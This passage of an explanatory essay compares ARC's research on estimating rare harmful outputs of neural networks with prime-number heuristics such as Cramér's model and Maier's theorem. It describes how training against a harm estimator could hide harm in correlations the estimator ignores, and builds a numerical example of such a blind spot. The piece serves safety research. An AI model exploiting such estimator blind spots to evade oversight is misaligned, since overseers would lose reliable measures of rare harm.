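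Networks can also be trained in response to an estimate, whereas the primes are fixed. Wu and colleagues propose training networks to lower an estimate of rare harm. This could make the harm rarer, or it could make the harm depend on relations that the estimator ignores, and nobody could tell which from the lower estimate alone. They think that handling networks chosen to defeat the estimator probably requires access to the process that chose them. The nearest equivalent in number theory is the "A or B" trick, in which somebody selects a true fact for its effect on the answer.

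Finally, experts have always chosen which random model to use for a question about primes, and they have sometimes chosen badly. ARC wants a program to do this work, using explanations that people may be unable to read. When a heuristic predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, any reader can object that one number in each pair is even. An equally simple oversight in an unreadable explanation could go unnoticed. In the version of its goal that includes training, ARC does not ask the estimator to verify the explanation either, and relies instead on a guarantee that the method is accurate on average over training runs.

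### What a failure like Maier's would look like

In Maier's irregular intervals, many small effects fail to cancel, although the predicted average over all intervals is correct. No source cited here describes a similar failure in a neural network, but such a failure is easy to construct.

A harmful output might occur when at least 600 of a network's 1,000 units output +1 rather than −1. If the units are independent and equally likely to output either value, the harmful output has a probability of about 1.4×10⁻¹⁰. But one input in a million might be of a kind nobody has thought of, on which each unit outputs +1 with probability 60 percent. The harmful output would then occur on about half of those inputs, so its overall probability would be about 5×10⁻⁷, nearly 4,000 times the estimate.

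The means and covariances would barely reflect this. Over all inputs, each unit's chance of being +1 rises from 50 percent to 50.00001 percent. The covariance between any two units is 4×10⁻⁸, which, summed over all pairs, raises the variance of the total from 1,000 to 1,000.04. An estimator that had every mean and covariance exactly right and assumed a bell curve would still put the probability near 10⁻¹⁰.

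Ten million random inputs would probably expose this particular failure. In a larger network, the same pattern could occur on inputs too rare to find by sampling. The errors could also be much larger than in number theory. For the intervals where Maier's theorem contradicts Cramér's model, the guaranteed deviations are at most about 11 percent. But when an output requires many units to agree, a slight shared tendency can multiply its probability by thousands.

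The contest revealed a similar but milder problem. The census reports that in the 32-layer networks, units close to the threshold between zero and positive tend to switch together, and more so with depth. Methods that treat each unit separately cannot represent this tendency. Those networks were random and the contest scored only averages, so the finding doesn't show how often trained networks produce rare outputs in this way.

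As with primes, the repair would be to identify the unusual cases and make a separate estimate for them. Buchstab supplied the relevant counts for primes, but for a network somebody would first have to discover that the unusual kind of input exists. A record of the training might help if training created the shared tendency, but probably not if the tendency arose by accident.

### What each side would count as success

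ARC's standard since 2025 has been the *matching sampling principle*. It is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that a program can use to estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. An explanation could state the answer to a single question, so the program has to be accurate on average over many related questions about the network. In a more practical version, a second program must also find the explanation in about the time that training takes, so training and explaining a network would together take about twice as long as training alone.

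The estimator also has to work from the network's structure. ARC gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs, when the only available argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an average of 1. ARC's ideal estimator would give 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because no structural argument suggests that the network outputs 1 on the other inputs too. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator should estimate 1 once it has that explanation.

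ARC does not claim to be close to this goal for trained networks, and its returning executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The step to trained networks would involve updating the explanation as training proceeds, and ARC expects it to be much more difficult. Wu and colleagues draw a bold consequence from the conjecture, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

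A critic can accept all the results on random networks and still doubt the programme. Cumulant propagation is ordinary statistics, so its success is little evidence that estimation and deduction share a single formalism. ARC also expected the best algorithms for random networks to avoid sampling entirely, and the contest has not borne this out, at least at 32 layers. The census called methods that track means and cumulants "closed as a competitor" for those networks. Its August update describes a more efficient way to carry the fourth-order information, which cut the error of the third-order method by 77 percent but was still about eight times worse than evenly spread sampling.

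ARC would consider it a breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-weight network. That might not persuade someone worried about rare outputs, because such a small network is easy to sample. A harder test would follow the example of Hardy and Littlewood's constant. Researchers would publish estimates for rare outputs of a trained network, and others would then run enough samples to check them.
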